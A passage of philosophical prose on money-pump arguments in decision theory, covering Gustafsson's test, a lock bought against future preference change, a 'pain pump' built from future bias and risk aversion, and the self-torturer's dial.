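Whether buying the lock leaves the holder of L where she would have been "without trading" depends on what we compare it with. If she had refused every offer, she would still have ended up with $100 in year 5 and would be $3 richer, so by that comparison buying the lock looks like a weak pump. If she had refused only the lock, she would have gone on to swap L for S.

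The same ambiguity affects Gustafsson's test. The buyer can object that she was never able to keep L without paying, because in year 0 she couldn't make her later self refuse the swap. Gustafsson rejects this excuse when the professor offers it, because the professor's own cyclic preferences prevent him from keeping A. The buyer's excuse is better, since she doesn't yet have the preference that prevents her from keeping L. Gustafsson also points out that binding oneself to a plan is an extra option and may have its own price. The lock is such an option. We can describe her $3 as a payment for L, which she already had, or for control over year 4, which she lacked.

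**The pain pump.** The patient need not violate independence. Her preferences on each day can satisfy all the usual axioms if she dislikes risk only because two hours of pain seem more than twice as bad to her as one. Armstrong's result would lead us to expect a violation because her preferences on any one day are transitive, but the pump works, as with the tickets, because her preferences change between the offers.

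She pays in pain instead of money, but this can still count as a money pump because Gustafsson allows payment in anything the person cares about. However, nobody gains from her extra minute of pain, and part of what troubles him about a money pump is that the trader gets something for nothing. Even if we count the loss against her, we may not be able to tell which preference to blame. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* concludes that future bias and strong risk aversion are irrational in combination, but that we should not infer that either is irrational alone.

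Every week, the self-torturer prefers having the dial at 0 and no money to having it at 1,000 with $10,000,000, so he ends up with an outcome he always considered worse than his starting point. But if we also count the good years he may have had on the way, it is no longer obvious that he would rather have refused the device.

Turning up the dial doesn't make him fail Gustafsson's test, because he gets money in return, but his preferences fail it in a different situation. Suppose the dial is at 0 and a trader asks for a small fee to leave it there. If the man refuses, the trader will offer him setting 1,000 with $10,000,000, then setting 999 with $9,990,000, and so on down to setting 1 with $10,000, stopping as soon as he accepts. The man would take setting 1 if it were the last offer left. He would therefore take setting 2 when it was offered, because he prefers it to setting 1, and by the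 same reasoning he would take setting 1,000 over setting 999. He expects that refusing to pay will leave him at 1,000, so he pays the fee in the first minute and the dial stays at 0.
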